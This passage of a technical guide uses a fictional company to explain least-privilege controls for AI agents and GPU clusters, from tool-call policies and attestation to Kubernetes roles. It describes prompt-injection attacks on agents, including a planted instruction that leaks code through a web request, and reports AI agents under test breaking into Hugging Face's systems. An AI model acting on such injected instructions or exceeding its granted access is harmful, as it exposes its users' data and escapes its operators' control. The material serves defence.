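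The example of Alice's email also shows why a company can't always list permissions in advance, since the user's request didn't mention Slack. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) measured this problem on AgentDojo. A plan drawn only from the user's request cut attack success by about 93%, and checking a call against it took microseconds. But at least 15% of ordinary tasks needed a tool the plan had left out. Stricter versions stopped more attacks but also flagged more legitimate calls.

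These reductions may not apply to newer agents. The 93% figure came from replaying recorded runs of an older agent, which attacks had misled 45.7% of the time. In a small live trial, the agent tested followed the planted instruction in none of 20 runs, even with no defence. Twenty runs are too few to show that an agent is safe, and *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* found high success rates for carefully crafted attacks. But a low attack success rate with a defence in place may partly reflect the agent's own resistance.

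### Approval fatigue

Engineers will keep reading approval requests only if they receive few. Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions that needed approval. Suppose each Halden engineer gives the agent fifteen tasks a day, and each task takes twenty calls. If the agent asked about every call, each engineer would get 300 requests a day. If every call led to a policy update and 6% of those updates were expansions, each engineer would still get 18.

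Halden can reduce the number of approval requests further by asking only about actions that are hard to undo or that send data outside the company. A fixed rule should decide the rest. One approval can also cover several related actions, such as reverting a commit and rerunning its tests, if the request lists them all. The authorization server should stop asking after one or two refusals, because an attacker who can trigger requests may keep sending them until Moe gives in.

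Halden should also measure whether approvals work. If an engineer has accepted 200 requests in a row, most within two seconds, the approvals probably provide little protection. The security team could occasionally send a harmless test request that an attentive engineer would refuse, and count how many people accept it. Progent's tests had a 0% attack rate with human review, but that result assumes a careful reviewer, and a busy engineer may do much worse.

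### Harmless permissions that leak data together

`coding-agent` may read `planner` and fetch public web pages, such as the routing library's release notes. Together, these permissions can leak Halden's code, though each looks harmless alone. A malicious instruction could have the agent read a file and then request `https://attacker.example/?d=` followed by the file's contents, which would send the code to the attacker's server. Halden could limit the agent to a list of approved websites, but that would make it less useful for research.

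The two permissions can also belong to different agents. If `coding-agent` reads confidential test results and passes them to `report-writer`, the second agent could publish them on the wiki without having had access to the originals. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking for such combinations across a company's agents at the design stage, to find those that need an approval or a check while the agents run. Ji and Wu (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, describe SEAgent, which checks during the task. It records how information moves between agents and tools, and applies rules based on the attributes of each.

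CaMeL, a 2025 system from researchers at Google and elsewhere, tracks individual pieces of data. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model processes outside text but can't call any tools. A separate interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each call, it checks that record against policies that CaMeL's developers wrote by hand. In Halden's case, the interpreter would have recorded that part of the web address came from `planner`, and a suitable policy would block the request. CaMeL is less suited to tasks like the one in Alice's email, where the next steps depend on something the agent has to read first.

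Blocking a flow of data can also prevent the agent from finishing its task. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that tracks information in a similar way, but when it blocks a call, it offers the agent a recovery plan that follows a permitted route. In tests, no attacks succeeded, compared with 30.0% to 39.5% when the researchers switched enforcement off. When they removed the recovery plans on a benchmark of long office tasks, one agent completed only 35.0% of its tasks, and still no attacks succeeded.

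### How much access remains open

An attack success rate covers only the calls an agent made. If the agent ignores a malicious instruction, the test records a success for the defence, even if the defence would have allowed the malicious call. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether defences would allow calls that the agent never made. In one AgentDojo task, a landlord's notice raises the rent, and the agent has to change scheduled payment 7 from 1,100 to 1,200. It also encounters a planted instruction to redirect payment 6 to an attacker. Both calls use the same tool, so a rule based only on the tool's name must allow both or block both.

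Sharma and colleagues generated 10,471 such tests from AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. They weighted each unneeded call by the harm it could do, from 1 for reading the user's own data to 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or money. They then computed:

```
leakage = weight of the unneeded calls that the defence allowed
          / weight of all the unneeded calls tested
```

They tested Progent, CaMeL and three other systems. AC4A has a model write one policy at the start of each task. Permission Assistant has a model predict whether the user would permit each call. Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, also judges each call separately. In the results below, the model Sonnet-5 writes the policies or judges the calls. The last two rows are included for comparison.

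| System | Leakage | Planted attacks it would have allowed | Ordinary tasks completed without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 25 of 609 | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 16 of 609 | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 34 of 609 | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 46 of 609 | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30.1% | 74 of 581 | 92.4% | 89.0% |
| List of the tools each task needs | 35.5% | 99 of 609 | Not tested | Not tested |
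| List of the exact calls each task needs | 0.2% | 1 of 609 | Not tested | Not tested |

Progent and AC4A left almost the same amount of access open, but agents completed 37 percentage points more tasks with Progent. In the rent example, Progent allowed the correct payment of 1,200 but also a payment of 0.01. CaMeL refused both, perhaps because the new amount came from a file that an attacker could have edited. CaMeL also refused about 41% of the calls that tasks were entitled to make, so part of its low leakage came from blocking legitimate work.

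Progent's figure counts each call once, at the earliest point where Sharma and colleagues tested it. Progent's policies get narrower as a task proceeds, and its leakage was 3.4% when the researchers tested calls throughout each task. The ranking of the first four systems is uncertain, because their margins of error overlap and AC4A's leakage varied between 9.6% and 13.6% in identical runs. AgentDojo's checks confirmed only 27% of the labels, and the rest depend on the researchers' rules for deciding which calls a task needs. The comparison may also be unfair to Auto mode, because the researchers tested this coding agent feature on banking, travel and office tasks and scored it on fewer calls.

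The list of exact calls leaked almost nothing, but the researchers compiled it from the benchmark's answers, and a new task has no such answers. Engineers run evaluations the same way every day, so Halden can come close to such a list for them with a hand-written policy. For less predictable requests, a model could write the policy within fixed limits that the platform team sets. Progent supports this, because a model-written rule can't override a general rule that forbids a call. Halden could use general rules to forbid all internet access from jobs and all changes to repositories that the agent's current user doesn't work on.

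## Controlling access to accelerators in a cluster

At 09:04 the scheduler accepts `coding-agent`'s request and numbers it 8841. Halden manages its GPU machines with Kubernetes, which receives neither Moe's access token nor the Cedar policy. A program called `job-starter` turns the accepted request into a pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs one or more containers. Separate controls then have to restrict the job to its four GPUs and its own files, and someone with the wrong permission could disable any of those controls.

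| Step | Control for job 8841 | Permission that would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Only signed requests with a valid access token reach `job-starter` | `impersonate`, which lets an account act as another user in Kubernetes |
| Scheduler | `job-starter` may create pods only in its team's namespace, `route-eval` | `escalate` or `bind`, which let an account exceed its own role |
| Quota | Pods in `route-eval` may use eight GPUs at once | Editing the quota |
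| Container | Kubernetes rejects privileged containers in `route-eval` | Relabelling the namespace |
| Device | The job gets four GPUs that nobody else is using | Relabelling the namespace |
| Network | Jobs can connect only to Halden's storage server | Editing the network rules |
| Storage | The job may read `planner-3.2` and the test routes, and write its own results | Creating storage volumes, or running other pods under the job's account |

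### Roles, quotas and admission rules

Kubernetes grants permissions through roles, which list types of resource and the operations allowed on them. Each Halden team has its own copy of `job-starter` with a role like this:

```
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: job-starter
  namespace: route-eval
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods"]
  verbs: ["create", "get", "delete"]
- apiGroups: ["resource.k8s.io"]
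  resources: ["resourceclaims"]
  verbs: ["create", "get", "delete"]
```

Neither Moe nor `coding-agent` has a Kubernetes account, so they can start jobs only through the scheduler. Administrators do have accounts, and Kubernetes normally stops them from creating a role with more rights than they have. According to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, the `escalate` and `bind` permissions remove that protection. Access to `nodes/proxy` is just as dangerous, because it lets the holder run commands in every pod on a machine and bypasses the audit log and admission rules. Monitoring programs often request it, but Halden gives its own the narrower `nodes/metrics` permission instead.

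Roles control who may create a pod but not what the pod may contain (Learnk8s, 2023). An attacker who controlled `job-starter` could request a privileged container, with nearly all the powers of the machine's administrator and access to every GPU and file on it. Admission rules prevent this by checking each pod's definition before Kubernetes accepts it. Halden labels `route-eval` with Kubernetes' built-in `restricted` standard, which blocks privileged containers and access to the host's folders or network. Halden also requires every image to come from `registry.halden.example` and every pod to use the service account `eval-job`.

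In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists tightening admission controls on its clusters and replacing the affected credentials among the company's responses.

The scheduler has already checked the team's GPU allowance, but an attacker who created pods directly would bypass that check, so Kubernetes also enforces a quota of eight GPUs for the namespace. Kubernetes has an older and a newer way to request GPUs, and a quota written for one may not count requests made through the other. Halden has to set a limit for each method it allows, or block one of them.

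### Devices, network and storage

Job 8841 uses the newer method, a resource claim:

```
apiVersion: resource.k8s.io/v1
kind: ResourceClaim
metadata:
  name: eval-8841-gpus
  namespace: route-eval
spec:
  devices:
    requests:
    - name: gpus
      exactly:
        deviceClassName: gpu.nvidia.com
        count: 4
```

When a claim requests four GPUs, Kubernetes finds a machine with four free, reserves them for the claim, and makes only those four available in the container. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Resource Allocation* lists this method as stable. *Dynamic resource allocation goes GA in Red Hat OpenShift 4.21* (Patil, 2026) reports that Red Hat made it generally available in OpenShift, its commercial version of Kubernetes. Device classes define which accelerators a claim can request. Kubernetes' *Good practices for Dynamic Resource Allocation as a Cluster Admin* recommends that only administrators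 and device drivers control these classes, and that people who deploy pods get access to claims in their own namespaces.

Administrators sometimes need to inspect a GPU that a job is using. Kubernetes' design document *KEP-5018* describes a special claim that allows this by skipping the normal allocation checks. Kubernetes accepts the claim only in a namespace with the label `resource.kubernetes.io/admin-access: "true"`. The design assumes that ordinary users cannot change namespace labels. Halden's ban on privileged containers depends on the same assumption, so mistakenly giving a user permission to edit these labels would let that user bypass both controls.

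Halden's network rules block every outgoing connection from `route-eval` except those to the storage server. These rules work only if the cluster's network software enforces them, which Halden can test by trying a forbidden connection from a pod. They generally do not cover the separate high-speed network that connects GPUs on different machines in large training clusters. A company with such a network also has to separate its teams' traffic in the network switches.

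Kubernetes gives the pod a short-lived token that names both the service account, `eval-job`, and the pod, `eval-8841`. The storage server uses the account name to let the job read the model and the test routes, and the pod name to let it write to `results/8841` but not to another job's folder. Someone with permission to create storage volumes might avoid these checks by mounting a folder from the machine itself. Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC* lists that permission as an escalation risk, along with permission to create requests for new certificates.

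On rented machines, the cloud company adds another set of permissions, also called roles. If Halden attached one role to a GPU machine, every job that could reach the machine's credential address could use that role, so it would need to cover all of their needs. Halden instead blocks jobs from reaching that address and gives each type of job its own cloud role through a Kubernetes service account, which Amazon and Google both support. In Amazon's cloud, the `iam:PassRole` permission can undo this separation because it lets a person attach an existing role to a new resource. An engineer who could start machines and pass an administrator's role to them would gain the administrator's access.

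### Clusters that run Slurm

Many research clusters use Slurm, an open-source scheduler. An engineer logs in to a shared machine and runs `sbatch --gres=gpu:4 --time=00:30:00 eval.sh`. A helper program, usually MUNGE, creates a credential that contains the engineer's user number and encrypts it with a key that every machine in the cluster holds. The Slurm controller decrypts the credential, checks that it is recent enough (by default, no more than five minutes old), and accepts the user number as genuine.

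Anyone with administrator rights on one machine can copy MUNGE's shared key and submit jobs as any user in the cluster. Slurm has had its own alternative to MUNGE since version 23.11, but it also relies on a shared key. An attacker who controls a single privileged container on a Slurm machine can therefore compromise authentication for the whole cluster, whereas in Kubernetes the damage depends on which credentials the attacker finds on the machine.

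Slurm enforces GPU limits for each account only if an administrator turns enforcement on. It restricts a job to its allocated GPUs only if the configuration includes `ConstrainDevices=yes`. Without that setting, a job that requested one GPU can access the others on the same machine. An optional login module, `pam_slurm_adopt`, refuses direct logins to machines where the user has no running job.

### ShadowRay

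Ray is an open-source framework for running Python programs across many machines. Teams often run it on top of Kubernetes or Slurm, which allocates the machines once and then doesn't control what Ray runs on them. Ray has its own web dashboard and job submission interface. Until late 2025, neither had a built-in login, so anyone who could connect to them could run code on the cluster.

In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been using exposed Ray servers to mine cryptocurrency and steal secrets. The servers didn't require a login, a flaw Oligo called ShadowRay (CVE-2023-48022). TechTarget reported a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, had fixed four related flaws but didn't consider the missing login a vulnerability. Ray is designed to run its users' code, and Anyscale expected them to keep untrusted machines away from the cluster.

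Many users did not. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a new campaign by different attackers and counts over 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, or more than 230,000 elsewhere in the article. Oligo had found only a few thousand at the time of its first report. The count doesn't establish how many companies the attackers harmed, because some of the servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and an exposed server has not necessarily been compromised. Oligo sells protection against such attacks.

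Ray has since added token authentication in stages:

| Ray version | What protects a new cluster by default |
|---|---|
| Before 2.52 | Nothing built in |
| 2.52 | Nothing, but the operator can turn on a token |
| 2.59 | A token on most local clusters; if none exists, `ray start --head` prints a warning and starts without one |
| 2.61 | A token on every cluster, unless the operator sets `RAY_AUTH_MODE=disabled` |

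The change has not settled the dispute. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), a public vulnerability database entry last updated in October 2026, still marks the flaw as disputed. Someone filed a separate report because the token was off by default in version 2.52. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) records that this report was rejected on the grounds that the default was consistent with the vendor's security model.

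Ray's token has most of the weaknesses of Halden's old `halden-prod` key. According to Ray's documentation, all machines and users in a cluster share one token, which never expires and is stored in an unencrypted file. It is sent over the network unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption. The token keeps out people who don't have it, but Ray can't use it to distinguish Moe from a colleague or give them different permissions. Ray also has a mode that authenticates callers with Kubernetes tokens, which suits a shared cluster better.

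Keeping Ray off the internet does not stop every attack. Versions before 2.52.0 have a second flaw, CVE-2025-62593, because they did too little to protect the dashboard from attacks through a web browser (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*). An attacker might therefore reach a private cluster through the browser of a developer who can connect to it. CISA confirmed on 17 August 2026 that attackers were using the flaw. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that American federal agencies had until 20 August to fix it or stop using Ray. Upgrading to version 2.52.0 or later fixes the flaw.

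If a Halden team needs Ray, the scheduler can start a small Ray cluster inside that team's namespace, give it a new token, and delete the cluster when the job ends. Network rules would allow connections only between the cluster's own pods and from the scheduler. Red Hat builds similar network restrictions into its AI platform, so teams do not have to set them up.

### Management controllers, shared accounts and container escapes

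Most servers have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the main board. Administrators use it to restart the server, replace its firmware or view its screen, even when the operating system isn't running. Kubernetes has no control over it. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw that let an attacker bypass the login on AMI's MegaRAC, a widely used type of controller software, and that received the maximum severity score of 10. AMI released a fix that month, but each server maker had to adapt it for its own machines. In June CISA confirmed that attackers were using the flaw.

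Halden puts these controllers on a separate network that jobs can't reach, and each has its own password. This protection is incomplete because an attacker with administrator rights on a server can often reach its controller from inside the machine. After such an attack, Halden should check or replace the controller's firmware and reinstall the operating system.

Shared service accounts create another way around the scheduler. Suppose the program that installs GPU drivers runs as a privileged pod on all forty of Halden's GPU machines, under an account that can read every secret in the cluster. An attacker who took over any one of those machines could use that account. Kubernetes' guidance is to keep powerful accounts off ordinary pods, run powerful pods on as few machines as possible, and keep untrusted pods off those machines. The driver installer must run on every GPU machine, so Halden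 can only reduce its permissions. Certitude's *Kubernetes RBAC Security Pitfalls* also recommends a separate account for each type of workload.

An attacker inside an ordinary container must first escape it to use such an account. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit that allowed this. The toolkit gives containers access to GPUs and runs with administrator rights. The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, let someone who controlled a container image take over the machine that ran it, and so reach the data and models of every other customer on that machine. It affected versions up to 1.17.7 and had a severity score of 9.0. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8, and in version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes. Wiz estimated that 37% of cloud environments were vulnerable.

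NVIDIA had already fixed a similar flaw in September 2024, but the fix was incomplete and a second one followed in early 2025. Halden's rule about approved images makes such attacks harder, but a company that rents GPUs to strangers has to run images it did not build, so it needs a stronger barrier than a container, such as a separate virtual machine for each customer.

### Sharing one accelerator

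Moe's job has four GPUs to itself. A test that needs only 5 GB of memory would waste most of an 80 GB GPU, so Halden also lets some jobs share a GPU.

| Arrangement | How it divides the GPU | Main weakness | Where Halden uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole device | One job has the GPU until it ends | Data may remain in memory for the next job | Confidential data, and any job that needs a full GPU |
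| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | Up to seven partitions, each with its own memory and processing units | Some parts of the chip are still shared | Small jobs from different Halden teams |
| Time-slicing | Jobs take turns on the whole GPU | One job can use up the memory or crash the others | Tests by a single team |

According to NVIDIA's documentation, time-slicing provides no memory or fault isolation between jobs. It helps keep an expensive chip busy, but Halden shouldn't rely on it to separate two users.

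MIG provides much better separation because the hardware itself assigns memory and processing units to each partition. But in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023), Zhang, Allen and colleagues found that partitions on NVIDIA's A100 still shared part of the circuitry that translates memory addresses. Two cooperating programs in different partitions could use it to communicate. An attacker couldn't use this method to read another user's memory, but a malicious program inside a confidential job could pass data to a cooperating program on the same chip.

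Jobs that use a GPU one after another can also leak data if nothing clears the GPU's memory between them. In January 2024 Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read data another had left in a GPU's fast local memory. On one AMD GPU, the researchers recovered about 181 MB for each query to a language model, enough to reconstruct the model's answer. Some chips from Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination had the same flaw, but the researchers did not find it on NVIDIA's. The affected companies released or planned fixes for many of their products. Slides from a talk at the Southern California Linux Expo recommend that the driver always clear GPU memory and operators avoid sharing a GPU between different types of workload.

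Memory-disturbance attacks can alter data instead of reading it. In one such attack, Rowhammer, a program accesses some rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto showed that this works on a GPU, NVIDIA's A6000. They changed eight bits, and changing a single bit in a stored model reduced its accuracy on an image test from about 80% to under 1%. The attacker's program had to run on the same GPU as the victim's, which time-slicing allows.

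NVIDIA recommended turning on error-correcting memory, which repairs single changed bits. On the A6000 this reduced the available memory by about 6% and slowed some machine-learning tasks by up to 10%. The researchers found no changed bits on an A100, which uses a different type of memory, but that doesn't prove the chip is immune. In 2026 the Toronto group's *GPUBreach* used changed bits to take control of the host machine. Error correction remains the main defence, although it can't always repair several bits that change together. NVIDIA turns it on by default in its recent data-centre GPUs, so Halden mainly has to check its older workstation cards.

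Even though job 8841 has whole GPUs, the other four of the server's eight GPUs may be running another team's job, so a flaw in the container software could expose both jobs. Halden accepts this risk for its own teams. For a customer's confidential routes, it reserves the whole server, and Certitude advises separate clusters where isolation matters. Some accelerators can also encrypt the data they process to protect it from the machine's operator.

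### The people and agents who run the cluster

Halden's administrators could undo every control in the first table. If they held those permissions permanently, a thief who stole one administrator's login could use them at any time. Halden instead grants them for a single repair. Suppose an administrator named Sara Holm has to fix a GPU driver on the machine `gpu-07`:

1. At 10:20 Holm requests the role `node-repair` on `gpu-07` for one hour, and gives the fault number.
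2. A second administrator, Emil Strand, checks the role, machine and duration, and approves the request. The approval system doesn't let anyone approve their own request.
3. Kubernetes moves the running jobs to other machines, and the storage server stops accepting requests from `gpu-07`.
4. Holm receives a certificate that works only on `gpu-07` and expires at 11:25.
5. After the repair, Halden reinstalls the machine from a clean image before it accepts jobs again.

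The last step matters because changes made during temporary access can outlast it. During her hour, Holm, or someone who had taken over her laptop, could have added a new login or altered the startup software, and the certificate's expiry would not undo either change.

Two-person approval also fails if one person can change the approval rules or create a second account, so those actions need approval from two people as well. An emergency account is necessary in case the approval system breaks. Halden keeps the credentials for this account offline and alerts the whole security team whenever someone uses the account.

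AI agents now do some of this work. Halden's `ops-agent` can restart a failed pod, stop sending jobs to a faulty machine and request `node-repair`, but it can't approve anything. A second agent should not count as the second person needed for approval, because if both agents run on the same model and read the same logs, a malicious instruction in those logs could mislead both.

Halden also separates permission to submit a job from permission to read a model's weights. Moe can have `planner-3.2` evaluated, but only the job's account can read the model's files. This separation is weak if the person who submits the job also chooses the code, because the code could copy the weights into the results. The Cedar policy pins the job to commit `7be2d15`, but that commit contains yesterday's change, which Moe may have written herself. Halden therefore requires a second engineer to review any change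 to code that runs with access to weights.

A limit on outgoing data provides some protection even if the reviewer misses something. Suppose the route planner's weights take up 2 GB and a normal evaluation produces 200 KB of results. If Halden limits each job's output to 10 MB, a thief would need 200 jobs to copy all the weights, or 50 after compressing them to a quarter of their size. Even 50 outputs of 10 MB would stand out among normal 200 KB results.

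Limiting outbound bandwidth works better for very large models. At 10 megabits a second, 1 TB of weights would take more than nine days to leave a cluster. Anthropic described such limits in May 2025, when it introduced its ASL-3 protections for models that could help someone build dangerous weapons. It also required two people to authorise access to model weights. Bandwidth limits are harder to apply to a machine that serves the model to customers, because that machine has to send out large amounts of text all day.

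### RAND's security levels

How much of this a company needs depends on who might attack it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels, each based on the kind of attack a developer at that level should probably be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
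| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One security specialist, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten specialists, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | One hundred specialists, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | One thousand specialists, years of work, $1 billion |

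Nevo and colleagues recommended steps that developers could take within about a year, including keeping weights on a small number of monitored systems, giving fewer people access to the weights, and restricting the interfaces through which programs use them. SL5 would require measures that didn't yet exist in a practical form, such as completely isolated networks and hardware that lets people use a model without being able to extract it. Nevo and colleagues doubted that a company could reach SL5 without government help.

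Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses these levels to recommend stronger security for models with more dangerous capabilities. The SL5 Task Force, a group of security and AI specialists, is trying to turn the highest level into detailed requirements that a data centre could follow.

The levels concern the theft of weights, so they are an incomplete guide for a cluster like Halden's. The ShadowRay attackers mostly wanted processing power, and a company could protect its weights very well while criminals mined cryptocurrency on its other machines. Halden's route planner is unlikely to attract a state agency, so SL3 is a reasonable goal. That level covers insiders, so the two-person approvals are worth the trouble even for a fairly small company.

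### Changes at Anthropic and OpenAI

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort at Anthropic that began in April, when Anthropic's security team judged that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. It set its clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, required internal services to verify each other's identity, and retired some services that several teams had shared. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic did not publish the number of accounts that still have standing access, so outsiders can't tell how large the reduction was.

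OpenAI made its changes after the July break-in at Hugging Face. In its August incident report, OpenAI acknowledged that many of its research workloads had shared one credential for an internal service. That shared credential had the same drawbacks as `halden-prod` at Halden.

The new design for OpenAI's research clusters starts from the assumption that an attacker may already control a job, a service or a whole machine. It includes these protections:

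- OpenAI is limiting outgoing connections to a short list of approved destinations, including connections that pass through shared services or private links to other systems.
- High-risk jobs may not reach the internet, even indirectly. If they need web content, they can use only a service that stores copies of pages. Other research jobs can get live pages through it case by case.
- Gateways and separate firewalls enforce the network limits, and additional controls are meant to stop a job or a compromised service from changing them.
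- Untrusted code written by a model has to run in a virtual machine, with one set of network controls around the virtual machine and another around the cluster.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that these jobs can still reach.

Halden already does some of this for job 8841, but Kubernetes enforces Halden's network rules on the same machine that runs the job, so an attacker who took over that machine could remove them. A separate firewall between the GPU machines and the rest of the company would still block the connection, as long as no account on those machines could change it.

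OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company is tightening access to model weights and setting clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Halden could give these powers to different people. Any administrator on duty should be able to stop a suspicious job immediately, since a mistaken stop wastes only some computing time. Restarting it should need approval from someone on the security team, because the engineers waiting for the results have a reason to decide too quickly that the problem is fixed.

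## Verifying an accelerator before releasing weights or data to it

That afternoon Moe wants to test `planner-3.2` on the confidential delivery routes of one of Halden's customers. Halden reserves a whole server for such data, but no server is free, so it rents a machine with one NVIDIA H100 GPU from a cloud company.

The roles, quotas and network rules that protected job 8841 are software, and whoever administers the host (the physical machine a job runs on) can change or bypass them. On the rented machine, the cloud company runs the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. An ordinary hypervisor can read the memory of all of them. Encrypting the files on disk does not prevent this, because the processor needs the weights and routes unencrypted while it computes. An attacker who steals an operator's login gets the same access as the cloud company,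 and Halden's Cedar policy has no effect on either.

The loading program for `planner-3.2` runs in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area that moves the barrier from software into the processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that the environment also turns off debugging features that someone could use to monitor or alter the program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP can protect an entire virtual machine this way, creating a confidential virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the hypervisor never holds. The cloud company can still switch the machine off, and a bug in Halden's own program could still leak the routes.

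TDX and SEV-SNP protect work on the CPU, but the weights and routes also have to reach the GPU. The H100 was NVIDIA's first GPU with a full confidential mode. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes this mode as extending the trust boundary from the CPU to the GPU, so that the two form one protected domain.

### From the chip's key to the decryption key

The key release described earlier for `planner-3.2` treated the rented machine's hardware as one unit. With an H100, Halden's key server, `keys.halden.example`, has to check the CPU and the GPU separately before it releases the two keys that decrypt the weights and the routes:

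1. During manufacture, NVIDIA gives each H100 a unique private key and a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The cloud company turns on the GPU's confidential mode and resets the GPU, which clears its memory. As the GPU starts, it accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and it records measurements of its firmware and settings. It then blocks the CPU from its protected memory and from nearly all its control registers.
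3. The cloud company starts Halden's image as a confidential virtual machine. The CPU measures the image, including the loading program that accepts only the files of `planner-3.2`.
4. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the virtual machine, authenticates the GPU and agrees on session keys with it. These keys encrypt the data and commands that pass between the CPU and the GPU.
5. The key server sends the virtual machine a random number. The GPU signs a report that contains this number and its measurements. The CPU signs a separate report containing the same number, the measurement of Halden's image, and a public key that the loading program has just generated.
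6. Two services verify the reports. Intel's checks the CPU, and NVIDIA's checks the GPU by comparing its measurements with reference values. Each service returns a signed result.
7. The key server checks both results against Halden's policy. If they pass, it encrypts the two decryption keys with the loading program's public key and sends them.
8. The loading program marks the GPU as ready, since the GPU runs no customer programs before then. It decrypts the weights and routes inside the virtual machine and sends them to the GPU over the encrypted link.

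Intel's documentation describes this arrangement with two independent verifiers. Halden can use the open-source program Trustee to evaluate the evidence and release secrets instead of writing the key server from scratch. NVIDIA's draft documentation explains how to connect Trustee to NVIDIA's verification service.

Halden needs both reports because they cover different things. The GPU's report does not cover Halden's program, so a key server that relied on it alone might send the keys to an ordinary virtual machine that the cloud company could read. The CPU's report does not show whether the attached GPU is genuine. The GPU's report also has room for only 64 measurements. Measuring every register and all the memory would be impractical, so NVIDIA chose the firmware and settings that matter most for security.

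The check is quick. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured about 1.18 seconds for the whole exchange on a machine with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H200, across 100 repetitions.

### One accepted and one rejected report

The cloud company first offers Halden the machine `rent-11`, and later `rent-12`. NVIDIA's verification service returns its findings as a signed token made up of claims. The table shows seven of those that NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines:

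| Claim | What it covers | `rent-11` | `rent-12` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match` | The GPU's report contains the random number sent to the GPU | `true` | `true` |
| `x-nvidia-cert-status` | The GPU's certificate is genuine and current | `valid` | `valid` |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-signature-verified` | The signature on the report is correct | `true` | `true` |
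| `secboot` | The GPU started with secure boot on | `true` | `true` |
| `dbgstat` | State of the GPU's debugging features | `disabled` | `disabled` |
| `measres` | The measurements match the reference values | `success` | `fail` |
| `x-nvidia-overall-att-result` | The overall result | `true` | `false` |

Halden's key server also checks the CPU's report, then releases the keys to `rent-11`. It refuses `rent-12`, although that machine has a genuine NVIDIA GPU with a valid certificate. The failed comparison could be due to tampering, a fault or a mistake in the reference values. An older version of the format lists the measurements that failed to match, which would help the cloud company investigate. The key server can refuse the keys without identifying the cause. It logs the refusal, and Halden runs the job elsewhere.

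The random number stops the operator of `rent-12` from reusing last week's good report, as long as the key server checks that the number in NVIDIA's token matches the one it just issued.

An overall result of `true` isn't enough by itself. NVIDIA's GPUs have a developer mode that turns performance tools back on, and an old driver with a known flaw can still match the reference values for that version. Halden's policy for releasing the keys is therefore stricter:

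```
release keys for planner-3.2 and customer-routes only if
  both verifiers accept their reports
  the random number is ours and under 60 seconds old
  GPU:  secboot = true, dbgstat = disabled
        driver version in {550.90.07}
        firmware version in {96.00.9F.00.01}
        device identifier in rented-gpus
  CPU:  image measurement = planner-loader-3.2
        platform identifier in rented-hosts
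```

The version numbers are examples from NVIDIA's documentation, and Halden would replace them after each security update. The two lists of machines limit the release to hardware Halden has rented.

### The key server and the image

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the service that holds the keys. The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient, and may already support rules about trusted execution environments. But anyone who took over Halden's administrator account at the cloud company could edit those rules and decrypt the weights without ever starting a confidential virtual machine. A server that Halden runs itself avoids that risk, but Halden must build it securely and check attestation reports correctly. The third option is to run the key service inside a trusted execution environment, so that the keys never exist outside it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic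 say RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this.

For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when a job has to load the weights. Halden logs every release instead, which is enough for a route planner.

Halden inspects the loading program and builds the image itself, but its customer may not want to rely on Halden's word. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file. The customer could then read the code, build the image and compare its measurement with the one in Halden's policy.

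### Native protection and bridging

An H100 protects data with its own hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this native support and contrast it with a design that connects a protected CPU environment to an accelerator without such hardware.

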